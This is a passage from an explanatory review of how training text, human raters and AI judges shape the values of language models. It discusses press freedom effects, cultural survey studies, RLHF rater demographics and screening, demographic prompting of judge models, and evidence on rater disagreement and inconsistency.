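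The researchers also studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, later repeated the comparison with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries.

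Other causes could contribute to this pattern. People in countries without a free press may write favourably about their governments for reasons other than state scripts, and developers may train models differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China, which ruled out the possibility that some languages draw warmer answers about any country. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* argues that a developer's home region affects the choice of text, the languages supported and the moderation rules, and that outsiders cannot easily separate these influences.

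Some developers already filter training text to limit state influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language text more strictly on certain topics, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the opposing view. It argues that Russian web text on gay rights, for example, reflects what people may legally publish rather than what society agrees on. Such filtering reduces the state's influence on the model but gives the developers' own judgement more weight.

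### Cultural values and unstable answers

Much of the evidence on culture comes from giving models the same questionnaires as people. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, later updated), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. They placed the answers on a map that social scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and concern for the environment.

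GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of people in Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from those of people in Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00). All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied more between traditional and secular values. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean may come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American developers, but their design cannot separate these possible causes.

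Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to the values of 71% of the 107 countries and territories, and cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could express values far from its default when prompted, as one would expect if prompts select whose text a model imitates. But for Finland the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so the model's answers as a Finn were less accurate than its default answers.

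Newer models show a similar pattern. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and found that the conclusions of Tao and colleagues held. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four more recent models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 40 countries and several rounds of surveys. The models were better at placing countries relative to one another than at tracking how each country's values had changed. Training text that spans many years could cause this, since it mixes a country's older values with its current ones.

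In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether survey answers measure a model's values at all. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a separate test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models to give reasons before the rating changed some of their preferences substantially.

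Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from 15 particular countries. Even after a program had optimised the prompts, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 1.94 times the gap between different countries' answers. Tao and colleagues measured the gap differently, which may explain why they reported improvements. They used a map that reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so errors on single questions can cancel out, whereas Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question.

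An earlier study found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In a later test, the model showed a ranking of this kind when given four options, all of which favoured one country, but it chose a neutral option every time one was added. The forced choices may still reveal a real but weak preference, but the results do not support the claim that the model would state such a ranking unprompted.

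Instability weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. Tao and colleagues varied how they described the respondent but kept the answer format fixed, so a quirk the models share, such as a preference for low numbers, could push several of them towards the same part of the map. Ceron and colleagues averaged over 72 versions of each statement, which guards against quirks of wording. Waight and colleagues avoided answer scales by comparing open-ended replies, which are closer to what chatbot users read.

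## Who rates the answers, and what are they told to look for?

Preference training depends on far fewer people than pretraining does. The best-documented rater pools had a few dozen to a few hundred members. The detailed descriptions date from 2022 and 2023 and cover the raters who shaped the first chatbots, so today's raters may be quite different.

### The first rater pools

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data company. Among the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, and 17% were American.

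Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a core of about 30 "select" workers, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A larger general group from Mechanical Turk mainly tried to provoke harmful answers. DeepMind's raters all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

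| Rater pool | Nationality or residence | Women (%) | White (%) | Under 35 (%) | University degree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (19 answers) | Ten nationalities | 44 | 32 | 74 | 89 |
| Anthropic, select (28 answers) | United States | 46 | 68 | 46 | 71 |
| Anthropic, general (115 answers) | United States | 52 | 82 | 25 | 64 |
| DeepMind | United Kingdom | 54 | 81 | 48 | – |

These raters differ from the public more clearly in education than in race or gender. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared Anthropic's general group with the US census and found that about two-thirds had a degree, against one-third of the population. Google's *LaMDA* (2022), which used 116 people to label unsafe answers, notes that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that the pool might not reflect the system's users.

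Volunteers can be just as unrepresentative. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes an open project in which volunteers wrote and rated conversations. The 270 people who answered its survey were overwhelmingly male, though their education varied widely. The organisers announced the survey on Discord, a chat platform, so it mostly reached people active there at the time.

A head count also gives every rater equal weight, even though some contributed far more training data than others. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the comparisons. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether, for example, older or more religious workers had chosen different answers.

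### What companies disclose now

Developers have since published less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what laboratories disclose, quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3 that outside platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". Anthropic's similar statement for Claude 4 lists the workers' tasks, such as choosing between answers, but does not describe the workers. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is also unknown.

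The work has moved to large data companies. Surge AI, whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company had contracted with over a million labellers. A short course for survey researchers from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) lists doctors, lawyers and linguists among the people who now label training data, alongside crowdworkers, academics and language models. Specialists are expensive and scarce, so developers use them for tasks that need their knowledge. A doctor may judge the accuracy of medical answers better than a random member of the public, but a pool of specialists is even less typical in education and income.

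According to Lambert, the buyer and the data company first agree on instructions, which can be long and full of special cases. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might then deliver comparisons in weekly batches for six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the data in early batches because of poor quality. Where quality is partly a matter of opinion, as with essays on immigration, discarding data gives the buyer another chance to remove judgements it disagrees with.

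### What shapes a recorded choice

Ratings depend on the instructions, on who passed the screening and on how the company pays raters, as well as on the raters' ages and nationalities. So even a complete list of those ages and nationalities would not show whose values the ratings record.

Instructions can reverse a rater's choice even when the rater's values stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The researchers also told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. On the immigration question, such a rule would favour an essay that surveys both positions, whether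 the rater held view A or view B.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took a looser approach, largely letting workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, in the hope that a variety of opinions would be useful. They still told workers that lying isn't helpful, and their longer instructions said that the assistant should be polite and should never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior".

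Screening affects who applies the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI labelled a set of sensitive texts and ranked some answers themselves, then tested how often candidates agreed with them, using a rough cutoff of 75% on both tests. They also scored candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, and asked which cultural groups' sensitivities each candidate felt able to judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets this procedure as treating raters as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' preferences at scale. Ouyang and colleagues had largely acknowledged this, writing that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

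Choosing raters who agree with the researchers can change a pool's politics without changing its demographics. Suppose a company tests candidates on 20 items and keeps those who match its researchers on at least 15. Candidates who share the researchers' politics match them on 80% of items on average, and the others on 70%. The first group then has an 80% chance of passing and the second 42%, so if the applicants were evenly split, 66% of those who pass will share the researchers' politics. If politics is unrelated to age and nationality among the applicants, the mix of ages and nationalities stays the same. InstructGPT's mostly Asian and Latin American raters could therefore have recorded judgements close to those of researchers in San Francisco.

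Some evidence suggests that the effect of screening was small. Unscreened raters whom OpenAI hired from the same companies agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters, so screening did not produce an unusually uniform pool. But fewer than 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, so little can be inferred from these rates about agreement on questions like immigration.

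Bai and colleagues chose workers who wrote well and held varied conversations with the model, without screening them for agreement with the researchers. They later found that the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. So a strict agreement test can remove the people who ask a model the hardest questions.

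How raters are paid affects how carefully they can work. Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task and Upwork workers by the hour. Anthropic's select group had similar numbers of each, but the Mechanical Turk workers made 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A preference for a confident answer with a fake link reflects the rater's working conditions more than their values. In the red-teaming project, some workers reused a template asking for insults that start with a given letter, which let them finish more tasks in the same time.

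Some recorded choices may not reflect a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research showing that people answer questions on which they have no real view, or form one on the spot from the wording. In two sets of preference data, they removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful. The inconsistent raters' answers leaned in a particular direction, so they added more than random noise. Screening out these raters may also remove real opinions along with careless answers.

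### When a model does the rating

AI feedback avoids the cost of hiring people, and Lambert notes that many newcomers use it for that reason. For the immigration question, it could work like this:

1. Developers write a principle, such as "choose the more balanced answer".
2. The model in training writes two answers.
3. A second model, the judge, receives the question, both answers and the principle, and has to choose one.
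4. A program records the judge's choice, or the probability that the judge gives to each option.
5. The developers use these records to train a reward model, or put them directly into DPO, just as they would use human choices.

The fourth step can turn a slight lean into a total one, just as setting the temperature to 0 can when a model writes. Suppose the judge always gives view A a 55% probability. If the program records only the likelier option, view A wins every comparison, whereas human raters with the same lean would choose it about 55% of the time. Recording the judge's probabilities instead avoids this problem.

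The people who write the principles, whether company staff or members of the public, influence the result, but the principles leave much for the judge to decide. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions for a judge that assessed whether an answer was harmful. The judge was supposed to use its "overall judgement" and consider whether the answer was offensive, but the instructions do not define "offensive". Some of the wording closely follows the instructions that Anthropic gave its human workers in 2022. For another task, the judge had to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, which makes an unrepresentative group the explicit standard.

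A judge model's ratings also reflect its own training text and earlier raters. For example, the developers of Apertus relied on a model trained by the Chinese company Alibaba to apply their Swiss charter. Models can influence human raters too. AAPOR's course warns that people who check a model's labels may show "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion.

### Whose judgements do AI judges reproduce?

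*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models as judges. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails, each on a five-point scale. The study compared their ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were on record.

They compared whole distributions of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. For one comment, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The study's measure of similarity is:

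similarity = 1 − (average number of steps that ratings must move)/4

The men's ratings would have to shift by an average of one step to match the women's, so the similarity is 0.75. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

When the prompt did not mention demographics, every model's ratings were closest to those of people with a college degree. All the base models and most of the post-trained ones were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. In base models, similarity was 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters, which is equivalent to moving about 36% of the ratings by one step. In post-trained models, the gap was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. Models matched men and women about equally well.

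The racial gap therefore exists before any preference training. Post-training seems to change which age group the models match best, since base models were generally closest to the oldest raters and most post-trained models to the youngest. Young rater pools like InstructGPT's could cause such a shift, but the study cannot show that they did, because its comparison covers every step between a base model and its released version, including supervised fine-tuning.

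Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution of ratings for one text often comes from one or two people. When the researchers matched the groups on number of raters, the groups stayed in the same order for the post-trained models and most base models, but the gaps between them shrank.

### Telling a judge whom to imitate

If a judge's default answers resemble those of White graduates, developers might ask it to answer as someone else. Occhipinti and colleagues tried this by adding a short profile to the prompt, such as "woman" or "Black woman". The profiles brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups named. Of the 12 post-trained models, the kind developers normally use as judges, five improved, two didn't change and five got worse.

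The averages for the post-trained models combine gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles brought these models closer to White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education. They moved the models away from women, Asian people, Black people and people with graduate degrees. The losses were largest for offensiveness, where asking a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. For politeness, similarity did not fall for any minority group. Larger models followed profiles no better than smaller ones.

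The next table shows why this happened for offensiveness. It compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the change the profile caused in post-trained models' ratings. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Profile | Group's real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
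| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated comments almost exactly as the average person did, but the models treated women as more easily offended. The models also exaggerated a real difference between Black raters and the average. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but giving the models an Asian profile raised their ratings. The models seem to apply a stereotype of each group, which improves their ratings only when it happens to shift them in the right direction.

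Adding more detail does not usually solve this. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on every combination of up to nine rater attributes. It measured agreement with individual raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On toxic comments, Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. Across the tasks, agreement usually peaked at one to three attributes, and the full profile did worse. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile at all. Adding race alone cut DeepSeek's agreement from 0.244 to 0.101.

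Part of the drop at the full profile may come from how the researchers reported the results. They show only the best score for each number of attributes, and eight attributes can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight. The best of 56 scores will tend to beat a single score even if detail makes no difference. However, chance does not explain the whole decline, because there are 70 sets of four, more than of any other size, and on toxic comments the best of them still scored lower than smaller sets.

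The attributes that best predicted people's ratings did not reliably help the models. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that an attribute was more useful when its subgroups reacted similarly to the same words. If liberals and conservatives react to the same words in opposite ways, for instance, a model has more trouble using a label such as "conservative".

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that, on offensive comments, race was the only attribute that improved any model's agreement with raters. This seems to contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, but the improvement is an average over all raters, and an average can rise while agreement with a smaller group falls. A developer who checks only the average could conclude that demographic profiles work, and then use them in place of the people whom the model misrepresents.

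### The Ghost Annotator

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, studied cases where a model gives a label that none of the human raters chose. They tested two Qwen and two Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four collections of online comments that people had rated for hate, violence, offensiveness or acceptability. The larger models were generally less likely to give such a label, but more confident when they did. A developer who uses a model as a judge and keeps only its most confident ratings would therefore not reliably remove the ones that no human rater shares.

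The researchers then asked which people each model resembles. For every human rating, they calculated a score for how badly it fitted the model's prediction. They summarised each rater by the quartiles of these scores, the three values that divide them into four equal parts. They summarised the model in the same way, but using only the cases where it disagreed with everyone, and called the result the Ghost Annotator. They then found the quarter of raters whose summaries were most similar to the Ghost Annotator. If demographics made no difference, about 25% of each demographic group would fall into that quarter.

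Only one collection had enough raters from different backgrounds for this comparison. When Lai and colleagues built the Ghost Annotator from the other three collections, about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa fell into the nearest quarter, the lowest share of ten groups. The highest share, about 29%, was for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The figures were almost the same for all four models. They conclude that the models share a bias against the young African men's judgements, and that it probably comes from pretraining text.

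The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The African group had 169 men, so chance typically moves the share by about three points, roughly the size of the shortfall. The researchers' checks showed that the similarity scores as a whole were not random, but did not establish that this group differs. The pattern also did not hold when they built the Ghost Annotator from the same collection as the raters. For the largest Llama model, the share of African men then rose to 27%, above the expected 25%.

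The measure is also indirect, because a rater can resemble the Ghost Annotator by having a similar spread of scores, without having chosen the same labels as the model. All four models had already been through post-training, so the study cannot show whether any bias came from their training text or from the people who rated their answers.

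## Do different people rate the same answer differently?

The choice of raters matters only if different people judge the same answer differently. Researchers have mostly tested this with ratings of how offensive, polite or safe a text is, rather than with choices between two chatbot answers. Average ratings do differ between groups, but people within each group also disagree a great deal.

### Beliefs and identity

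Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short online posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts disparaged Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearing not aimed at any group. The participants then answered questions about their identity, politics and attitudes. The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with ratings of offensiveness. A positive number means people who scored higher on the attitude found the posts more offensive, and a dash means the study reported no significant link.

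| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.45 | – |

Judging by squared correlations, participants' racist beliefs accounted for 26% of the variation in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts, and their politics for 14%. Gender and race accounted for much less. Women rated the posts more offensive than men did by about a third of a standard deviation, which corresponds to about 2.5% of the variation. Black participants rated them 3.85 out of 5 on average and White participants 3.59. This difference accounted for about 1% of the variation, partly because few participants were Black.

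Conservative raters were more lenient than liberal ones on the anti-Black posts and stricter on swearing. Adding conservatives to a rater pool would therefore make it more lenient on some texts and stricter on others.

The study found no significant differences in offensiveness ratings for posts in African American English, even between Black and White raters. But in a second study, where 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives found the posts in that dialect more offensive and more racist. Some of those posts contained swearing or slurs, which may explain part of the difference.

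The link with racist beliefs is partly circular. The questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some of the posts expressed much the same views. People who agreed with a post were unlikely to call it racist. The correlation still matters for rater pools, because companies can balance a pool by race and gender without learning anything about these beliefs.

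### Offensiveness and politeness in a national sample

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. The samples matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, and in another, 506 people rated 3,718 work emails for politeness. The table shows the average gap between two groups' ratings of the same text on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the other recorded traits.

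| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters minus White raters | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Women minus men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Aged 60–64 minus aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree minus high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

A gap of 0.29 is equivalent to moving 29% of the ratings by one step. Sap and colleagues found a similar gap, 0.26, between Black and White raters on anti-Black posts. Education made no clear difference to ratings of offensiveness, but graduates rated the same emails as less polite.

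These gaps are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Each person rated about 50 texts, and the statistical model adjusted for the text but not for the rater's habits, so it counted one unusually strict person as about 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. This matters most for small groups, such as the Hispanic raters, who rated comments 0.41 points lower than Asian raters did.

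Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with the original scores for the Reddit comments. White raters' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters' averages. Pei and Jurgens concluded that the original raters were probably White. But each comment had only about nine new ratings, most of them presumably from White people, so the White averages contained less random error. That alone would raise their correlation.

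Some disagreement comes from mistakes rather than values. In a reading test with known answers, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than people with a high-school education. A rater who misreads a long chatbot answer may also record a preference that a second reading would change.

### Is this conversation safe?

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings closer to those that developers use in safety training. Raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In one group, 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations. In another, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of a further 990. The raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy.

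*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate people, includes an example from the larger set. After some friendly small talk, the chatbot tells the user that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this reply was unsafe for any reason. They might disagree about whether it was merely polite or a hurtful rebuff.

Most projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, so the result depends heavily on who the raters are. If 40% of people would call an answer unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 32% of the time. With 104 raters, the number that Aroyo and colleagues kept after quality checks, a majority would call it unsafe less than 2% of the time.

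The groups also differed in how much their members agreed, though the ranking depended on the measure. White raters most often chose the same label as others in their group, and multiracial raters least often. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, Latino raters agreed most. The correction matters because raters who call nearly every conversation safe will often match even if they disagree about which few are unsafe.

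### What do people want from a chatbot?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked them to rate models' answers to questions they chose themselves. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100 on a slider. All of the participants spoke English, and despite the range of birth countries, the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

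Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Qualities such as factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so opinions varied widely. These stated priorities only weakly matched the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers, so a questionnaire about priorities is a poor substitute for ratings of real answers.

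A ranking of chatbots based on such scores can depend on who the raters are. Suppose raters in one country give chatbot X an average of 70 and chatbot Y an average of 60, while raters in another give X 55 and Y 65. X then comes first overall only if more than half of the raters live in the first country.

The topics people choose can also change a ranking. PRISM participants decided what to talk about, and Kirk and colleagues found that some topics were more common in certain groups, although every topic drew a varied mix of people. A chatbot could rank lower in one group because people in that group asked harder questions, even if they wanted the same kind of answer as everyone else.

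### When groups answer alike

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between groups. The researchers asked 550 people, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit it to an anxious team. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas, and the researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that showed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness.

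American and English raters both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Women and men differed by at most two percentage points on any of the four traits. The largest gap between age groups was six points, on empathy. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic action most often.

Each of these figures averages hundreds of dilemmas, so differences between groups could cancel out. In Sap and colleagues' study, for example, conservatives were more lenient than liberals on one kind of post and stricter on another, and averaging over both kinds would have made the two groups look more alike. The near-equal rates show that no large group was much more empathetic or impulsive overall, but the groups may still have disagreed about particular dilemmas.

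### Can demographics predict one person's rating?

Even when two groups' average ratings really differ, knowing a person's group may be little help in predicting their ratings. In POPQUORN, the average rating was 0.29 points higher among Black raters than among White raters. Suppose that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen Black rater would then give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if race made no difference. With equal numbers in each group, race would account for about 2% of the variation in ratings.

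Individual quirks mostly cancel out in averages, so the average rating from 100 Black raters would be higher than the average from 100 White raters about 98% of the time. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern in group averages also explains individual behaviour.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested how well group membership predicts individual ratings of toxic comments. They grouped raters by one attribute at a time, such as age, and gave each subgroup its own layer in a neural network. This model predicted ratings no better than one without demographic information or one that assigned people to groups at random. They concluded that demographics could not explain how people rated.

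Zhang and Çöltekin used the same toxicity data but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the earlier design needed more ratings per person than the data contained, and that looking at one attribute at a time misses how a person's circumstances combine. Their models used all the recorded attributes together, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. They evaluated the models with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a model misses toxic labels or raises false alarms.

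| Model | Hate speech (F1) | Toxicity (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Text only, with a separate output for each rater | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Text plus combined attributes | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Same, also trained to group people who rate alike | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The improvement is large, but demographics may not be the main cause. One text-only model learned from majority labels but was tested on individual ones. The other learned a separate output for each of more than 2,000 people, often from 20 or fewer ratings each. Neither result shows how well a text-only model shared by all raters would do if it learned directly from individual ratings.

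The test also used new texts but mostly the same raters. A combination of seven or eight attributes may fit only one or two people, so the model could have learned those people's habits rather than their groups' views. If so, the results would be compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' view that individual differences matter most.

A stricter test uses new raters as well as new texts. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) ran this test on 1,400 random splits of a large hate-speech dataset. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a comment labelled hateful above one labelled not hateful. Including raters' demographics tended to raise AUC when raters had mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. Clear training examples make group patterns easier to learn, and those patterns can matter when raters disagree about the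 test comments.

In one favourable case, adding demographics raised AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%, while shuffling the demographics among raters lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable case, adding demographics left AUC at 92.3%. Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses demographics mainly when predictions from the text are uncertain. It scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than text alone on the large dataset and about 2 to 4 points higher on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings.

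How a model receives information about the rater also matters. When Cai and Zafarani simply described the rater in the prompt, three models' AUC on POPQUORN fell by 2 to 8 points. They cite several studies, including a 2025 one by Orlikowski and colleagues, which found that adding demographics helped little or even did harm. Occhipinti and colleagues similarly found that profiles often make AI judges less like the people described.

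Raters' demographics therefore seem to help slightly in predicting their ratings, mostly on disputed texts. Even a small difference between groups can matter in preference training, because a reward model learns from the whole pool's choices. Suppose that, on a question about immigration, 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer answer A. Knowing a rater's group would let someone guess that rater's choice correctly only 55% of the time. But if the starting model is evenly split and β is 0.1, training that fully optimized its objective would produce a model that gives answer A 88% of the time with raters from the first group and 12% with raters from the second.

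### Are the ratings preferences at all?

These comparisons assume that a rating records a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three ways in which this can fail:

- **Non-attitudes.** Some raters have no view to record. In a classic study from 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question months apart were essentially random.
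- **Constructed preferences.** Other raters form a view on the spot, so the wording can change it. People respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.
- **Different readings of the question.** "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

These problems need different remedies. Developers can discard or give less weight to non-attitudes, improve questions that produce constructed preferences, and define vague terms such as "helpful". Asking the same question twice can expose non-attitudes and constructed preferences, but not differences in how raters define a term, because a rater may apply their own definition consistently.

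Some people in PRISM scored an identical exchange with the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a standard reply to "Hello". The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. A rater could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

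These examples show that some ratings are unstable, but it is harder to tell how common this is. In an appendix comparing about 44,000 pairs of scores that the same person gave on similar prompts, 55% of the pairs differ by at least 15 points. But PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening message, and pairing those answers would produce up to 48,000 pairs. Much of the 55% therefore probably comes from different answers to the same message, which people have good reason to score differently.

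The evidence on wording is cleaner, though it rests on only three pairs of prompts. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and the two prompts in each of these pairs make the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater scored two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

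Working conditions might also shift a person's ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from labelling disturbing material, may start to reward different answers. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements could shift in the same direction, so collecting more ratings would not cancel the shift. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

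### Who is lost when inconsistent raters are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 18.6% for reversed harm verdicts comes from PluriHarms. They split the raters at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five people to vote on each prompt. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

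These counts are hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 18.6%. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of a set of about 91, while all 28 changes would be 18.6% of a set of about 150. The figure may therefore combine both comparisons, in which case removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts (17 of about 150).

The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. This is another weakness, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a safety question about self-injury at 10 and a request for instructions at 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates both at 90. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing them leaves a stricter pool of raters.

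Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether demographics predicted inconsistency among 97 of the raters, and found only small effects, though even these can matter when a cutoff removes half the pool. After adjusting for other traits, women's inconsistency scores were 0.044 higher than men's, about half the standard deviation between raters (roughly 0.09). If that estimate is right, removing the less consistent half would exclude roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men. But the true difference could be zero, and 97 people are too few to rule out similar effects for smaller groups.

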